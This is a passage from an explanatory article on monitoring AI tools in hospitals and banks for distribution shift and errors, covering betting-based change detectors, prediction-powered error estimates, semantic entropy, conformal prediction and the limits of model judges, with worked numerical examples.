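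Ratings also miss errors that users don't notice. In the pilot, omission was the most common reason physicians gave for a negative rating, but they could report only the omissions they knew about, such as a missing family doctor or earlier test results. The only hallucination they reported was a statement that the team was considering palliative care. The statement wasn't in the record, but the physician knew it was true.

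A positive rating doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. One physician gave a response a thumbs-up but commented that it had described the patient's eye surgery incorrectly. A dashboard that counted only the thumbs would have recorded that response as a success.

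## How can a change in inputs or outputs be detected early?

A hospital can monitor the documents instead of relying on users' reports. A program gives each document a score as it enters or leaves the model, and raises an alarm when the scores no longer resemble earlier ones. Such a monitor could reveal that a vendor has replaced a model even if nobody has complained.

Xie suggests several scores for detecting a change early, including how often people correct the output, how consistent the retrieved documents are, and the error rate for a particular group. An alarm could lead to a human review, a switch to a backup system, or the suspension of one feature.

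### False alarms and delay

The *false-alarm interval* is the average number of observations before a monitor raises an alarm when nothing has changed. The *detection delay* is the number of observations between a real change and the alarm. Requiring more evidence before an alarm makes false alarms rarer but lengthens the detection delay.

Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, show how large this trade-off is. For good detectors,

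delay ≈ ln(A) / I

where A is the guaranteed false-alarm interval and I is the average amount of information each document gives about the change. If the change shifts the average score by d standard deviations, and the scores vary roughly like a normal distribution, then I = d²/2. The formula is exact only in the limit of very large A, so it gives rough figures in practice.

Suppose a clinic scores each AI-drafted note by the number of words the doctor changes, and an update to the tool shifts the average. The approximate delays are:

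| False-alarm interval | Shift of 0.5 standard deviations | Shift of 0.25 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 notes | 37 notes | 147 notes |
| 1,000 notes | 55 notes | 221 notes |
| 10,000 notes | 74 notes | 295 notes |

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 18 notes to the delay in detecting the larger shift. The size of the shift affects the delay more, because halving it makes the delay four times as long. A clinic that writes five notes a day and chooses an interval of 1,000 notes between false alarms would have a false alarm about every 200 days and would detect the larger shift in about 11 days.

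A long average interval doesn't rule out early false alarms. Suppose a monitor raises a false alarm on the first note in 99 runs out of 100, and after about 100,000 notes in the remaining run. Its average interval is also about 1,000 notes. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) uses such a monitor as a counterexample. The detectors of Saha and Ramdas limit early false alarms because their chance of raising one within the first m observations is at most m/A. With A = 1,000, that is at most 10% in the first 100 notes.

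### Why a fixed measure can miss a change

Most monitors track a measure chosen in advance. A hospital that tracks the length of its discharge summaries, for example, will notice an update that makes them longer, but not one that makes the model ignore letters from outside cardiologists while the summaries stay the same length.

A broader measure might catch both. A program can convert each document into an *embedding*, a list of several hundred numbers that represents its content, and measure how far that embedding is from the average of earlier ones. But embeddings also vary with ordinary differences between patients, which can easily hide a change in one aspect of the summaries.

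Checking many measures for any change creates false alarms. If a hospital tests 100 measures at the usual 5% level, about five will appear to have changed by chance, even if none has. Searching through many trading strategies causes the same problem.

Even knowing what will change may not be enough to build a good fixed measure. In one test in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience rose from 52% to 88%. One fixed monitor used an embedding of a written description of exactly this change, but it was still slow to detect it, apparently because the description didn't match how real reviews differ from one another.

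### Betting on the next document

Zhou and colleagues let the monitor switch to a new measure as data arrive, but it must select the measure before processing the next document. It then bets that the next document will fit its estimate of what has changed. If nothing has changed, no such bet can win on average, so false alarms stay under control even though the measure keeps changing.

Each time a new document arrives, the program estimates from the documents so far when a change might have happened. It then trains a classifier, a small statistical model, to tell the documents after that point from those before it. The classifier f scores any document between 0 and 1, and a higher score means that the document looks more like the recent ones.

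When the next document X arrives, the program compares its score with the average score of a *calibration set*, which contains m documents Z₁ to Zₘ from before any change. The difference is the return on the bet:

r = f(X) − [f(Z₁) + … + f(Zₘ)] / m

If the classifier gives the new document 0.9 and the calibration documents 0.5 on average, the return is 0.4. The program then updates its total evidence M:

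M_t = (1 + M_(t−1)) · (1 + λr)

M is like a pot of money. For each document, the program adds one dollar to the pot and bets a fraction λ of the total (λ was 0.5 in the experiments). The new dollars are necessary because nobody knows when a change will come, and a single dollar bet from the start might have lost most of its value by then.

The program raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α, a threshold the hospital sets. Suppose the threshold is 100, M starts at 0, and λr is 0.2 for every document. M is then 1.2 after the first document, (1 + 1.2) × 1.2 = 2.64 after the second and 4.37 after the third. It reaches 86.4 after the fifteenth and about 104.9 after the sixteenth, which triggers the alarm.

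With a threshold of 1,000, the alarm would come at the 29th document. With the original threshold and a weaker guess that makes λr only 0.05, it would come at the 36th. Real returns vary from document to document and are often negative, so M usually rises much less smoothly.

The threshold also sets a minimum for the false-alarm interval. If nothing has changed, the bets have an average return of zero, so on average the pot grows only by the dollar added with each document. If the alarm requires a pot of at least $100, an average of at least 100 documents must therefore arrive by the time of a false alarm. In general, the false-alarm interval is at least 1/α.

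This argument comes from *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022). Its guarantees are exact for any amount of data, but it requires knowing the true average score before the change. Zhou and colleagues replace that average with an estimate from the calibration set, so their guarantee is *asymptotic*, meaning it holds only as the calibration set grows without limit.

In simulations, 30 calibration documents were enough to keep the actual false-alarm interval at or above the target in nearly all cases. The main problems occurred with only 10 calibration documents and a target of 10,000.

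The guarantee also needs several assumptions:

- The documents are independent of one another, and before the change they all come from the same distribution.
- The calibration set is a random sample from that distribution, and the program never uses it to choose a guess.
- The classifiers aren't so flexible that their average on the calibration set is a poor estimate of their true average.

Hospital notes can easily break the assumption of independence, because one patient may have several notes and one doctor may edit every note in the same way.

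### What changed at UCSF?

Zhou and colleagues also tested the method on notes from the rheumatology department of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). An AI scribe drafted a note of each patient visit, and the clinician edited it. The vendor updated the model on 25 February 2026 and disclosed the date but no details of the change.

The researchers had 300 notes from the 60 days before the update and 190 from the 60 days after. They monitored the clinicians' edits to one section of the note, the history of the present illness. In each trial, the monitor received 100 notes drawn from before the update, followed by 150 from after it. All the adaptive monitors detected the change substantially faster than the fixed ones.

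One of the adaptive monitors used a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to suggest what had changed. The model listed key phrases for each note, a program grouped them, and the model turned the groups that had changed most into yes-or-no questions. This monitor was slower to detect the update than one based on embeddings, probably because many things had changed at once. It had been the fastest on the restaurant reviews, where only one thing changed. The median trial cost $13.59, which seems affordable for a hospital department.

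The questions also gave the hospital's staff an idea of what to look into. Questions about unneeded content, or its removal, applied to 79% of notes on average before the update and 60% after it. Many of the rheumatologists thought the update was an improvement and said the notes had a better structure, less unnecessary information and more precise details about medication.

The evidence on clinical content is less clear. Questions about clinical corrections or gaps applied to 56% of notes before the update and 61% after it. The share of notes to which the question about corrections to diagnostic information applied rose from 38% to 59%, while the share for the question about missing or wrong treatment details in the draft fell from 59% to 43%. The program had picked these questions because their answers seemed to have changed, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

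More clinical corrections could mean that the new drafts contained more clinical errors, or that clinicians had less clutter to delete and more time to check the rest. Fewer edits could come from better drafts or from automation bias. The number of notes also fell by more than a third, so perhaps a different mix of clinicians was using the tool.

The monitor correctly detected a change, which was probably for the better overall. An alarm is therefore a reason to look at the notes, but it isn't enough to justify switching off the tool. The researchers also drew notes at random from each period, which removed any gradual drift within a period and, in that respect, made the experiment easier than real monitoring.

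### Change and harm

Two changes in inputs of similar size can have opposite effects on a model's errors. Cao trained a model on Californian census data to predict people's incomes, then applied it to data from other places. The inputs from Washington, DC, and South Dakota differed from the Californian ones by similar amounts, but the error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. A monitor that measured only the size of the change in inputs would have given similar readings for both.

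Hospital data show the same problem. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses records of 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals to study a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. The researchers looked for changes in the distribution of the model's outputs, a method that requires no labels.

The monitor found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of the troponin test, which measures heart damage, although the change seemed important. It did detect a shift at another hospital when the number of BNP tests changed. Among patients with respiratory disease, the model then became worse at ranking those who died above those who survived. The area under the curve, which measures this ranking ability (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), fell by 0.12.

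A monitor that averages over too long a period can miss a sharp but temporary change. Subasri and colleagues found no shift when they treated the whole Covid-19 period as one block, but they found one in April 2020, during the first wave, when they used a 14-day window.

*Diagnosing and remediating harmful data shifts*, a 2023 preprint of the same research, counted any statistically significant shift as harmful. By that definition, the monitor found a harmful shift for patients aged 45 to 64, although the area under the curve did not fall. Statistical significance shows that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and with enough patients even a harmless difference will be significant.

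*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a method designed to avoid alarms about harmless changes. It runs one monitor on the inputs alone and another, which needs labels, on the model's errors. When the inputs shift mildly, the method gives more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new ones and raises an alarm only if the errors still look unusual.

One of their examples is a sepsis model. If more young adults arrive, the method adjusts by giving more weight to the young adults already in the calibration data. If the patients are much older than any in those data, the method has no suitable cases to give weight to, so it raises an alarm. If a new microbe makes children unusually ill while the ages of the patients stay the same, only the error monitor reacts, which suggests concept drift.

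### Estimating the error rate from a few labels

A hospital has to estimate the model's error rate to know whether a change is harmful, but labels for this are scarce. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few verified labels with many predicted ones. A second model answers the same questions as the monitored model, and any disagreement counts as a predicted error.

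At each time step, the estimated error rate is

η · (predicted error rate on unlabelled cases) + (true error rate on labelled cases) − η · (predicted error rate on labelled cases)

where η controls how much the estimate relies on the second model.

Suppose a hospital produces 1,600 summaries in a month and a physician checks 100 of them, chosen at random. The physician finds serious errors in 12% of the 100, while the second model predicts errors in 7% of them and in 8% of the other 1,500. The second model's rate is 5 percentage points too low on the checked summaries. With η = 1, the estimate adds that difference to the 8%, giving 8 + (12 − 7) = 13%.

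The estimate is unbiased even if the second model is poor, because that model's average mistake appears in both predicted rates and cancels out. A poor second model can still make the estimate noisier, so the method sets η from past data so that it relies less on the second model when its predictions correlate only weakly with the true errors.

How much the predictions help depends on ρ, the correlation between predicted and true errors. With n labelled and N unlabelled cases per step and the best choice of η, the variance of the estimate, compared with using labels alone, is

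1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N)

With one labelled case for every 15 unlabelled ones and a correlation of 0.6, this is about 0.66. Without predictions, the hospital would need roughly 1.5 times as many labels to get the same precision, or about four times as many if the correlation were 0.9. The correlation could be low for the errors that matter most, because the second model may make the same mistakes as the first.

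The monitor raises an alarm when the lower confidence bound on the average error rate since monitoring began exceeds the upper confidence bound on the original rate by more than a chosen tolerance. The method guarantees a limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, which is stricter than guaranteeing a long average time between false alarms. Zhang and colleagues set this limit at 25% in most of their tests, and a lower limit would delay the alarm.

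The researchers tested the method on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model, with several sets of questions. Two of the sets were medical. PubMedQA covers biomedical research, and CMExam comes from the Chinese medical licensing exam. Each time step had one labelled question and 15 unlabelled ones. From step 200 on, they introduced questions that a larger model had got wrong.

The average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The method raised an alarm at around step 500, compared with 530 for a monitor that used only the labels. The predictions therefore shortened the delay by 12%, from about 250 steps to 220. In a comparison of second models, the average alarm came at step 450 with GPT-4.1 and at step 509 with a small Qwen model.

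These results mix medical and general questions, so they don't show how well the method works for medicine alone. Zhang and colleagues also monitored a small version of MedGemma, a model specialised in medicine, and again found that predictions led to earlier alarms. In that test, the questions gradually changed from medical ones to another subject, but a hospital would be more concerned about a change from familiar medical cases to unfamiliar ones.

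A more serious limitation is that the method monitors the average error rate since the beginning. Suppose the rate is 5% for a year and then jumps to 15%, and the tolerance is 5 percentage points. The average passes 10% only after the higher rate has lasted a year. A hospital could avoid this delay by restarting the monitor every month or so, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

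### When should a hospital pay for more labels?

A hospital that checks one summary in 100 may have to wait a long time for its next label, and Cao calculated how much this delays an alarm. Let τ be the highest acceptable error rate, r the error rate after a harmful change, and b the share of cases that the hospital labels in normal times. If the hospital decides which cases to label only from the results of earlier labels, its worst-case delay is at least about

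ln(A) / h + 1/b

where A again sets how rare false alarms are, and h measures how much evidence each label provides:

h = r · ln(r/τ) + (1 − r) · ln((1 − r)/(1 − τ))

For a limit of 10%, a new error rate of 20% and A = 1,000, h is 0.044, so the hospital needs about 156 labels. With b = 1%, it may also wait up to 100 summaries for the first label, which brings the total to about 256 summaries. This total assumes that the hospital starts checking every summary as soon as the change begins to show. If it kept checking only one in 100, it would need about 15,600 summaries to collect 156 labels.

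Inputs can be monitored without labels, so Cao uses them to decide when to collect labels. A shift in the inputs triggers intensive label checks, but the alarm depends only on the labels. If a harmful change also shifts the inputs, these checks can remove the wait of 1/b. Cao adds ordinary label checks to catch concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

A harmless shift also triggers the checking, and in Cao's experiments the program then requested almost every label. A hospital would probably need to limit the checking. For example, a physician could check 200 summaries after a shift, and the hospital could then treat the new mix of patients as normal if the error rate is acceptable. The betting monitor could trigger this check, and its questions about what had changed could help the physician decide which summaries to read first.

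### Financial text

Financial text changes all the time, so a monitor that tests for any change would keep raising alarms, most of them correct but useless. Companies report new figures every quarter, annual reports arrive within a few weeks of each other, and the news changes subject. Thomas and colleagues found that even in general web text, the drift within one collection over the years could be as large as the distance between two separate collections.

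Banks already have a way to check forecasts when conditions constantly change. They forecast their *expected shortfall*, the average loss on their worst days, and regulators want to know whether these forecasts are too low. *On E-Backtesting* (2026) describes a way to test this by betting against the forecasts. The money from these bets tends to grow when losses are larger than the forecasts allow for. *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026) extends the method and applies it to daily forecasts for the NASDAQ.

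The bet tests whether the bank's forecasts are adequate, and they can remain adequate when the market changes. A more turbulent market doesn't by itself make the bet profitable, because the bank can raise its forecast. A bank could monitor a language model in the same way, by testing whether the model's error rate stays below a limit rather than whether the filings resemble last quarter's.

A bank can check figures from the main financial statements against their XBRL tags, so it has little need for predicted labels there. Prediction-powered monitoring would be more useful for figures in prose, which an analyst has to check by hand. The analyst could check a random sample, and a second model could answer the same questions for all the filings.

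The betting monitor could track analysts' edits to the model's summaries, much as it tracked clinicians' edits at UCSF. The bank should take its calibration set from the same type of filing and the same season, or the monitor will detect the difference between annual and quarterly reports. The bank could also renew the set every quarter, but if the model gets slightly worse each quarter, every new set will contain the latest decline, and the monitor may never raise an alarm.

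News articles create a further problem because they aren't independent. If 50 outlets republish the same agency report, the program may win 50 bets on one piece of evidence. With λr at 0.2, 16 copies would be enough to reach a threshold of 100. A bank would have to remove the copies first, and separate articles about the same event would still overlap.

In the hypothetical week when short-term borrowing freezes, a betting monitor would probably detect the change in the news quickly, giving analysts a good reason to read the lender's report themselves. But the monitor couldn't show that the model was wrong to call the quarter solid. Prediction-powered monitoring couldn't either, because the bank would have no verified labels from that week to correct the second model's predictions.

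## Which individual answers should a person check?

Monitoring a stream of notes can show that something has changed, but not which notes are wrong. To decide which answers a person should check, a hospital or bank needs a score for each one. It can then send the doubtful answers for review and accept the rest. *Abstention* means that a system passes a case to a person instead of answering.

The score can come from asking the model the same question again, measuring how unusual the input is, using a statistical method called conformal prediction, or having a second model judge the first. All of these can help on familiar inputs, but a distribution shift can make them less reliable without any visible sign.

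### Asking the same question again

A model that is guessing will often guess differently the next time. When researchers asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for example, a model sometimes named the right gene mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a score. The model answers a question several times, and a program groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as agreement. *Semantic entropy* measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

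SE = −Σ P(c) · ln P(c)

Here P(c) is the probability that an answer falls in group c, and the sum runs over all groups. In the discrete version, P(c) is the share of the sampled answers in that group, so this version works even if the vendor doesn't reveal the model's probabilities. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If six name G12C and four name G12D, it is −(0.6 · ln 0.6 + 0.4 · ln 0.4) ≈ 0.67.

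Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and tasks, including questions from the life sciences. On average, the chance that a wrong answer had a higher entropy than a right one (the area under the curve) was 0.79. It was 0.69 for ordinary entropy, which counts every change of wording as disagreement.

Semantic entropy also needs no training examples. Another detector, trained on answers marked right or wrong, performed worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions. This is some evidence that semantic entropy is more robust to shift, but only for shifts between public question sets and with models from 2023.

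The method has also had a medical test. Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, put 706 questions about medical images to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, 15 times each, and discarded the questions with high entropy. With the stricter of two cutoffs, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7% to 76.3%, but only 334 questions were left. GPT-4.1's rose from 54.8% to 68.3% on 499 questions. (The paper's summary gives 63.8%, which doesn't match the results for its two datasets.)

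The stricter cutoff, an entropy of 0.3 using base-10 logarithms, still allows a lot of disagreement. A question passes even if nine of the 15 answers give one diagnosis and six give another, because the entropy is then 0.29.

The filter cost about $0.72 per question, most of it for comparing the 15 answers. Epic's summaries contain about 60 statements each, so checking every statement at that price would cost about $43 per summary, although checking text without images is probably cheaper. The study didn't test how the filter performs when the kind of case changes.

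The probability that a model assigns to its own answer is another signal, and it takes less computation because it requires only one run. On medical exam questions, *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports that this probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an area under the curve of 0.82 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for GPT-4o. The probability is most useful when the answer is a single letter. In a discharge summary of hundreds of words, a low probability may only mean that the model could have phrased something differently.

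### Errors that come back every time

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can't catch an error that it makes every time, and often misses one that it makes almost every time. If the model has a 70% chance of giving a particular wrong answer on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that ten runs all give that answer is about 3%. If the chance on each run is 95%, it rises to about 60%.

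Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured the problem on trivia and science questions. They called an error *self-consistent* if 15 further answers all meant the same as the original wrong one. Semantic entropy had an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones, which is about chance (0.5) or worse. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. As models improve, the remaining errors may therefore be harder to catch by repeating the question.

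In the radiology study, GPT-4.1 answered 31 questions about abnormalities consistently enough to pass the stricter cutoff, but only three of those answers were right. In finance, a model that mixes Tesla's revenue figures from two reports will calculate the same wrong growth rate no matter how often an analyst asks.

Unfamiliar cases may produce more errors of this kind. In the invented discharge summary, the antibiotic fits the familiar pattern so well that the model would probably identify it as the cause on every run.

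*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) proposes combining entropy with a small classifier trained to predict whether an answer is correct. Tan and colleagues found that such classifiers, which use the model's internal activations, detect self-consistent errors better than entropy does. But they can do worse on questions unlike those they were trained on. For Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions, the area under the curve was 0.79 when the classifier had trained on the same dataset and 0.73 when it had trained on the trivia questions. The classifiers also require access to the activations, which a hospital using a vendor's hosted model usually doesn't have.

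### Distance from familiar cases

A distance score ignores the answer and asks how unusual the input is. A common choice is the *Mahalanobis distance*,

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

where x is the input's embedding, μ is the average embedding of known cases, and Σ is a matrix that records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. With a single number, D is the distance from the average in standard deviations. If notes average 500 words with a standard deviation of 100, an 800-word note has a distance of 3. With several numbers, D also picks up odd combinations, such as a child's weight with an adult's dose, even if each number is ordinary by itself.

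*Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (Park, Awadalla and colleagues) found that this distance and a related measure detected unfamiliar skin images, lung sounds and movement data with high accuracy. When the researchers turned the distance into a confidence score, participants disregarded results with low scores. The models tested were older ones, each built for a single task, and none read text.

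The link between distance and error is weaker for language models, as Kellogg and colleagues argue. The documents in the two invented cases look ordinary and would probably have small distances, while a harmless new template could have a large one. Distance is more useful for narrower tasks, such as detecting that oncology notes have started to reach a tool the hospital tested only in cardiology.

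### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Suppose a model sorts messages from patients into four levels of urgency and gives each level a probability. The hospital takes n past messages with verified levels as its calibration set and gives each a score:

s = 1 − (probability the model gave to the right answer)

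It chooses an acceptable miss rate α and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For a new message, the *prediction set* contains every level whose score would be at or below the threshold.

With 99 past messages and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th score. If that score is 0.8, the set contains every level with a probability of at least 20%. A message with exactly one level in its set goes through without review, and any other message goes to a nurse.

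The guarantee is

P(right answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

and the reason is simple. If the new message is of the same kind as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places among the 100 scores, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This requires *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally probable. The model itself can be poor, in which case the sets will simply be large.

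Even without a shift, the 90% guarantee is only an average over all cases and over possible calibration sets. Half the messages might get a list of all four levels, which always contains the right one, while the other half get a single level and go unchecked. Coverage could then be 100% for the first half and only 80% for the second. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) also warns that an unlucky calibration set can lead to poor coverage. With 99 calibration cases and a 90% target, true coverage usually lies between 83% and 95%.

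*Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026) uses a version of conformal prediction that limits the share of wrong facts among those the system accepts. Models were underconfident on drug labels and overconfident on radiology reports, so a cutoff set on drug labels would probably let too many errors through on radiology reports. The paper sets a separate cutoff for each domain and leaves changes over time to future work. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found that most models became more uncertain on medical questions when "abstain" was one of the options, so the form of the question can also affect which cases a person sees.

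### Why the guarantee fails after a shift

If new cases are harder than old ones, their scores tend to be higher, so a new score is no longer equally likely to rank anywhere among the old ones. The right answer then falls outside the set at a rate above α.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, calibrated 16 open models on one exam subject and tested them on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects, including business and health. Every model's coverage fell well below the 90% target on some pairs, and several models fell well below it on more than half. The researchers' method gives more weight to the calibration questions that most resemble the new ones. It raised every model's median coverage but made the prediction sets somewhat larger.

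The weights depend only on the text of the questions, so this remedy suits covariate shift but can't correct for concept drift. If a guideline changes, the new questions look just like the old ones, and the old answers still set the threshold.

The method can fail badly without warning. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested it on five conventional kidney-disease risk models, none of them a language model, with a coverage target of 90%. Four met the target on the original data, but coverage for all five fell below 25% on patients from a different hospital database. The logistic regression model gave a single answer for every one of these patients, so a rule that sent uncertain cases to a doctor would have sent none, although about three quarters of those answers were wrong.

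Changing the model's settings can also break the guarantee, even if the patients stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested eight small models on general exam questions. It varied the temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most likely answer, and how coarsely the computer rounds the model's numbers. Average coverage was 90.2% when the settings were the same for calibration and use, but 63.9% when they differed.

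Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.25. The set then contains the first two answers. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the second answer drops out, even if it is the right one. The smaller set makes the model look more certain, although it has no new information. A vendor could make such a change to save money and never mention it.

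### Model judges and second vendors

A model judge can compare a summary with the record and flag unsupported statements. This can work well on ordinary notes, and the detector that checked Epic's summaries mostly agreed with physicians. Kellogg and colleagues recommend that judges screen all outputs and people review the flagged ones. They add that each judge needs validation and continuing oversight for each quality it grades.

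A judge from another vendor may still share the first model's mistakes, although many organisations would prefer one on the assumption that its mistakes will be different. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Some of the excess must come from wrong options that would tempt anyone. But more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so the best available judge may share more of the first model's mistakes than a weaker one would.

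Suppose each of two models is wrong on 5% of notes. If their errors are independent, the second model will be right on 95% of the notes that the first gets wrong, and comparing their answers will expose nearly all the errors. If the second model is instead wrong on half of those notes, and 60% of its wrong answers there match the first model's, the comparison will miss 30% of the first model's errors.

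Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. The larger Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The two results are compatible because Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, while Llama-3.1-70B presumably got many of Tan and colleagues' questions right. Tan and colleagues also used open-ended questions, which allow many more wrong answers than a list of four options.

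Adding judges doesn't necessarily help. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models labelled students' difficulties in maths tutoring sessions. They agreed with one another more than with the human labels, and their majority vote was no closer to the human labels than the best single model's labels were. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of grading model, though some of those errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters. The systems in ClinEdge also tended to choose the same wrong options.

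The most favourable evidence for checking answers with a second vendor's model comes from software. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, not from using two vendors. A cheaper model from another vendor did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. None of the material was medical or financial.

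A person is probably a better second check than another model. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, cite a study of 2,133 written cases in which physicians' errors differed from models' errors more than the models' errors differed from one another. This advantage can disappear if the person or the model sees the other's answer first. In another trial they cite, a model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered second, and in 3% when it answered first. Amoei and colleagues therefore want clinicians to record their judgment before they see the model's.

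They also want each hospital to measure, before it adopts a tool, how often clinicians and the model are wrong on the same cases. In their invented example, clinicians are wrong on 9.5% of cases and the model on 7.5%. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.095 × 0.075 ≈ 0.7% of cases, but the hospital finds 1.5%, about twice as many. The idea is sound, but the test needs a daunting number of cases. Clinicians and a model whose errors really were independent would pass it in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000.

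### The number of flags can stay the same

Whichever score it uses, a hospital will probably judge the flag by how much work it creates and how often it proves right. Both can look healthy while the flag is failing. Suppose a hospital produces 1,000 notes a day, of which 2% are wrong, and the flag catches 80% of the wrong notes and 10% of the good ones. After a shift, 5% of notes are wrong, and the flag catches only 40% of them:

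| Notes per day | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 20 | 50 |
| Wrong and flagged | 16 | 20 |
| Good but flagged | 98 | 95 |
| All flags | 114 | 115 |
| Wrong and missed | 4 | 30 |

The reviewers have one more note to read, but missed errors have risen more than sevenfold. The flag seems slightly better than before, because 17% of the flagged notes are wrong, up from 14%. A stream monitor that tracked the number of flags would not detect the rise in missed errors.

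The missed errors are all among the notes that nobody reads, so someone has to read a random sample of those. The error rate among unflagged notes rises from 4 in 886 (0.45%) to 30 in 885 (3.4%). At a rate of 3%, the chance of finding at least one error in n notes is 1 − 0.97ⁿ. For this to reach 95%, the hospital needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.97) ≈ 98.4

or 99 notes. If reviewers notice only half of the errors they read, the effective rate is 1.5%, and the number rises to 199.

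A sample of 99 notes would contain at least one error 36% of the time even before a shift, so one error doesn't prove that a shift has occurred. Two or more errors would be better grounds for an investigation, since they would appear in about 7% of samples before the shift and 85% after it.

The sample can also be used to estimate what share of errors the flag catches. If reviewers find 20 errors among the flagged notes and 3 in a random 99 of the 885 others, the estimated number of missed errors is 3 × 885 / 99 ≈ 27. The flag then catches about 20 of 47 errors, or 43%. A single day's estimate is very rough, because three errors in 99 notes are compatible with about 6 to 76 missed errors. The hospital should therefore pool several days. The method of Zhang and colleagues could sharpen the estimate by adding a second model's predictions, but it also needs a random sample. If physicians checked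 only flagged notes, its correction would apply only to such notes.

Amoei and colleagues partly disagree. They propose that reviewers check cases with warning signs, such as unsupported citations or answers that change from run to run, instead of a fixed share of all cases. This finds more errors per hour, and it is the right way to choose most of the cases to review. But reviewing only cases with known warning signs would miss the shift in this example. They also propose recounting errors on samples from practice, which would catch the shift if the samples included notes without warning signs.

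### Spending the reviewers' time

At three minutes a note, checking the 114 flagged notes would take 5.7 hours a day, and checking another 99 random notes would take about five more. Few hospitals could spare that much staff time. Checking 20 random notes a day would take one hour and reach 99 on the fifth day, but by then the flag in the example would have missed about 150 errors. Discharge summaries are likely to take longer than three minutes each, because the reviewer has to read the patient's record to find omissions.

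A slightly stricter flag could free up time for reviewing the random sample. If it flagged 8% of the good notes instead of 10%, reviewers would have about 20 fewer notes to check each day. If it then caught 75% of the wrong notes instead of 80%, the hospital would miss one more error a day, but the sample would give it a way to discover that it was missing 30. Mixing the random notes with the flagged ones, unmarked, might also reduce automation bias, because reviewers couldn't assume that an unflagged note was fine.

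Some notes should go to a person whatever their score. Checking a note is worthwhile when

p · d · H > c

where p is the chance that the note is wrong, d is the chance that the reviewer notices, H is the harm the error would do, and c is the cost of the check. If a wrong dose of a blood thinner does 1,000 times as much harm as a wrong appointment time, it deserves a check at a thousandth of the error rate. A cutoff based only on the model's uncertainty ignores H.

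Kellogg and colleagues expect very high-risk uses to keep needing human oversight, and Amoei and colleagues would add rare, atypical and urgent cases. A bank could require a person to check payment instructions, large loans and the kinds of figures that models are known to misread, such as numbers in prose. These rules don't depend on the model's confidence, so they still apply when the model is confidently wrong. If a doctor had to read every summary of a severe drug reaction, the doctor would have seen the invented discharge summary and might have asked about the new heart drug. In the lender's case, the bank would need a rule that an analyst reads every lender's report while short-term borrowing is frozen, and someone would have to decide when a freeze has begun.

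## Who is required to monitor, and what must they record?

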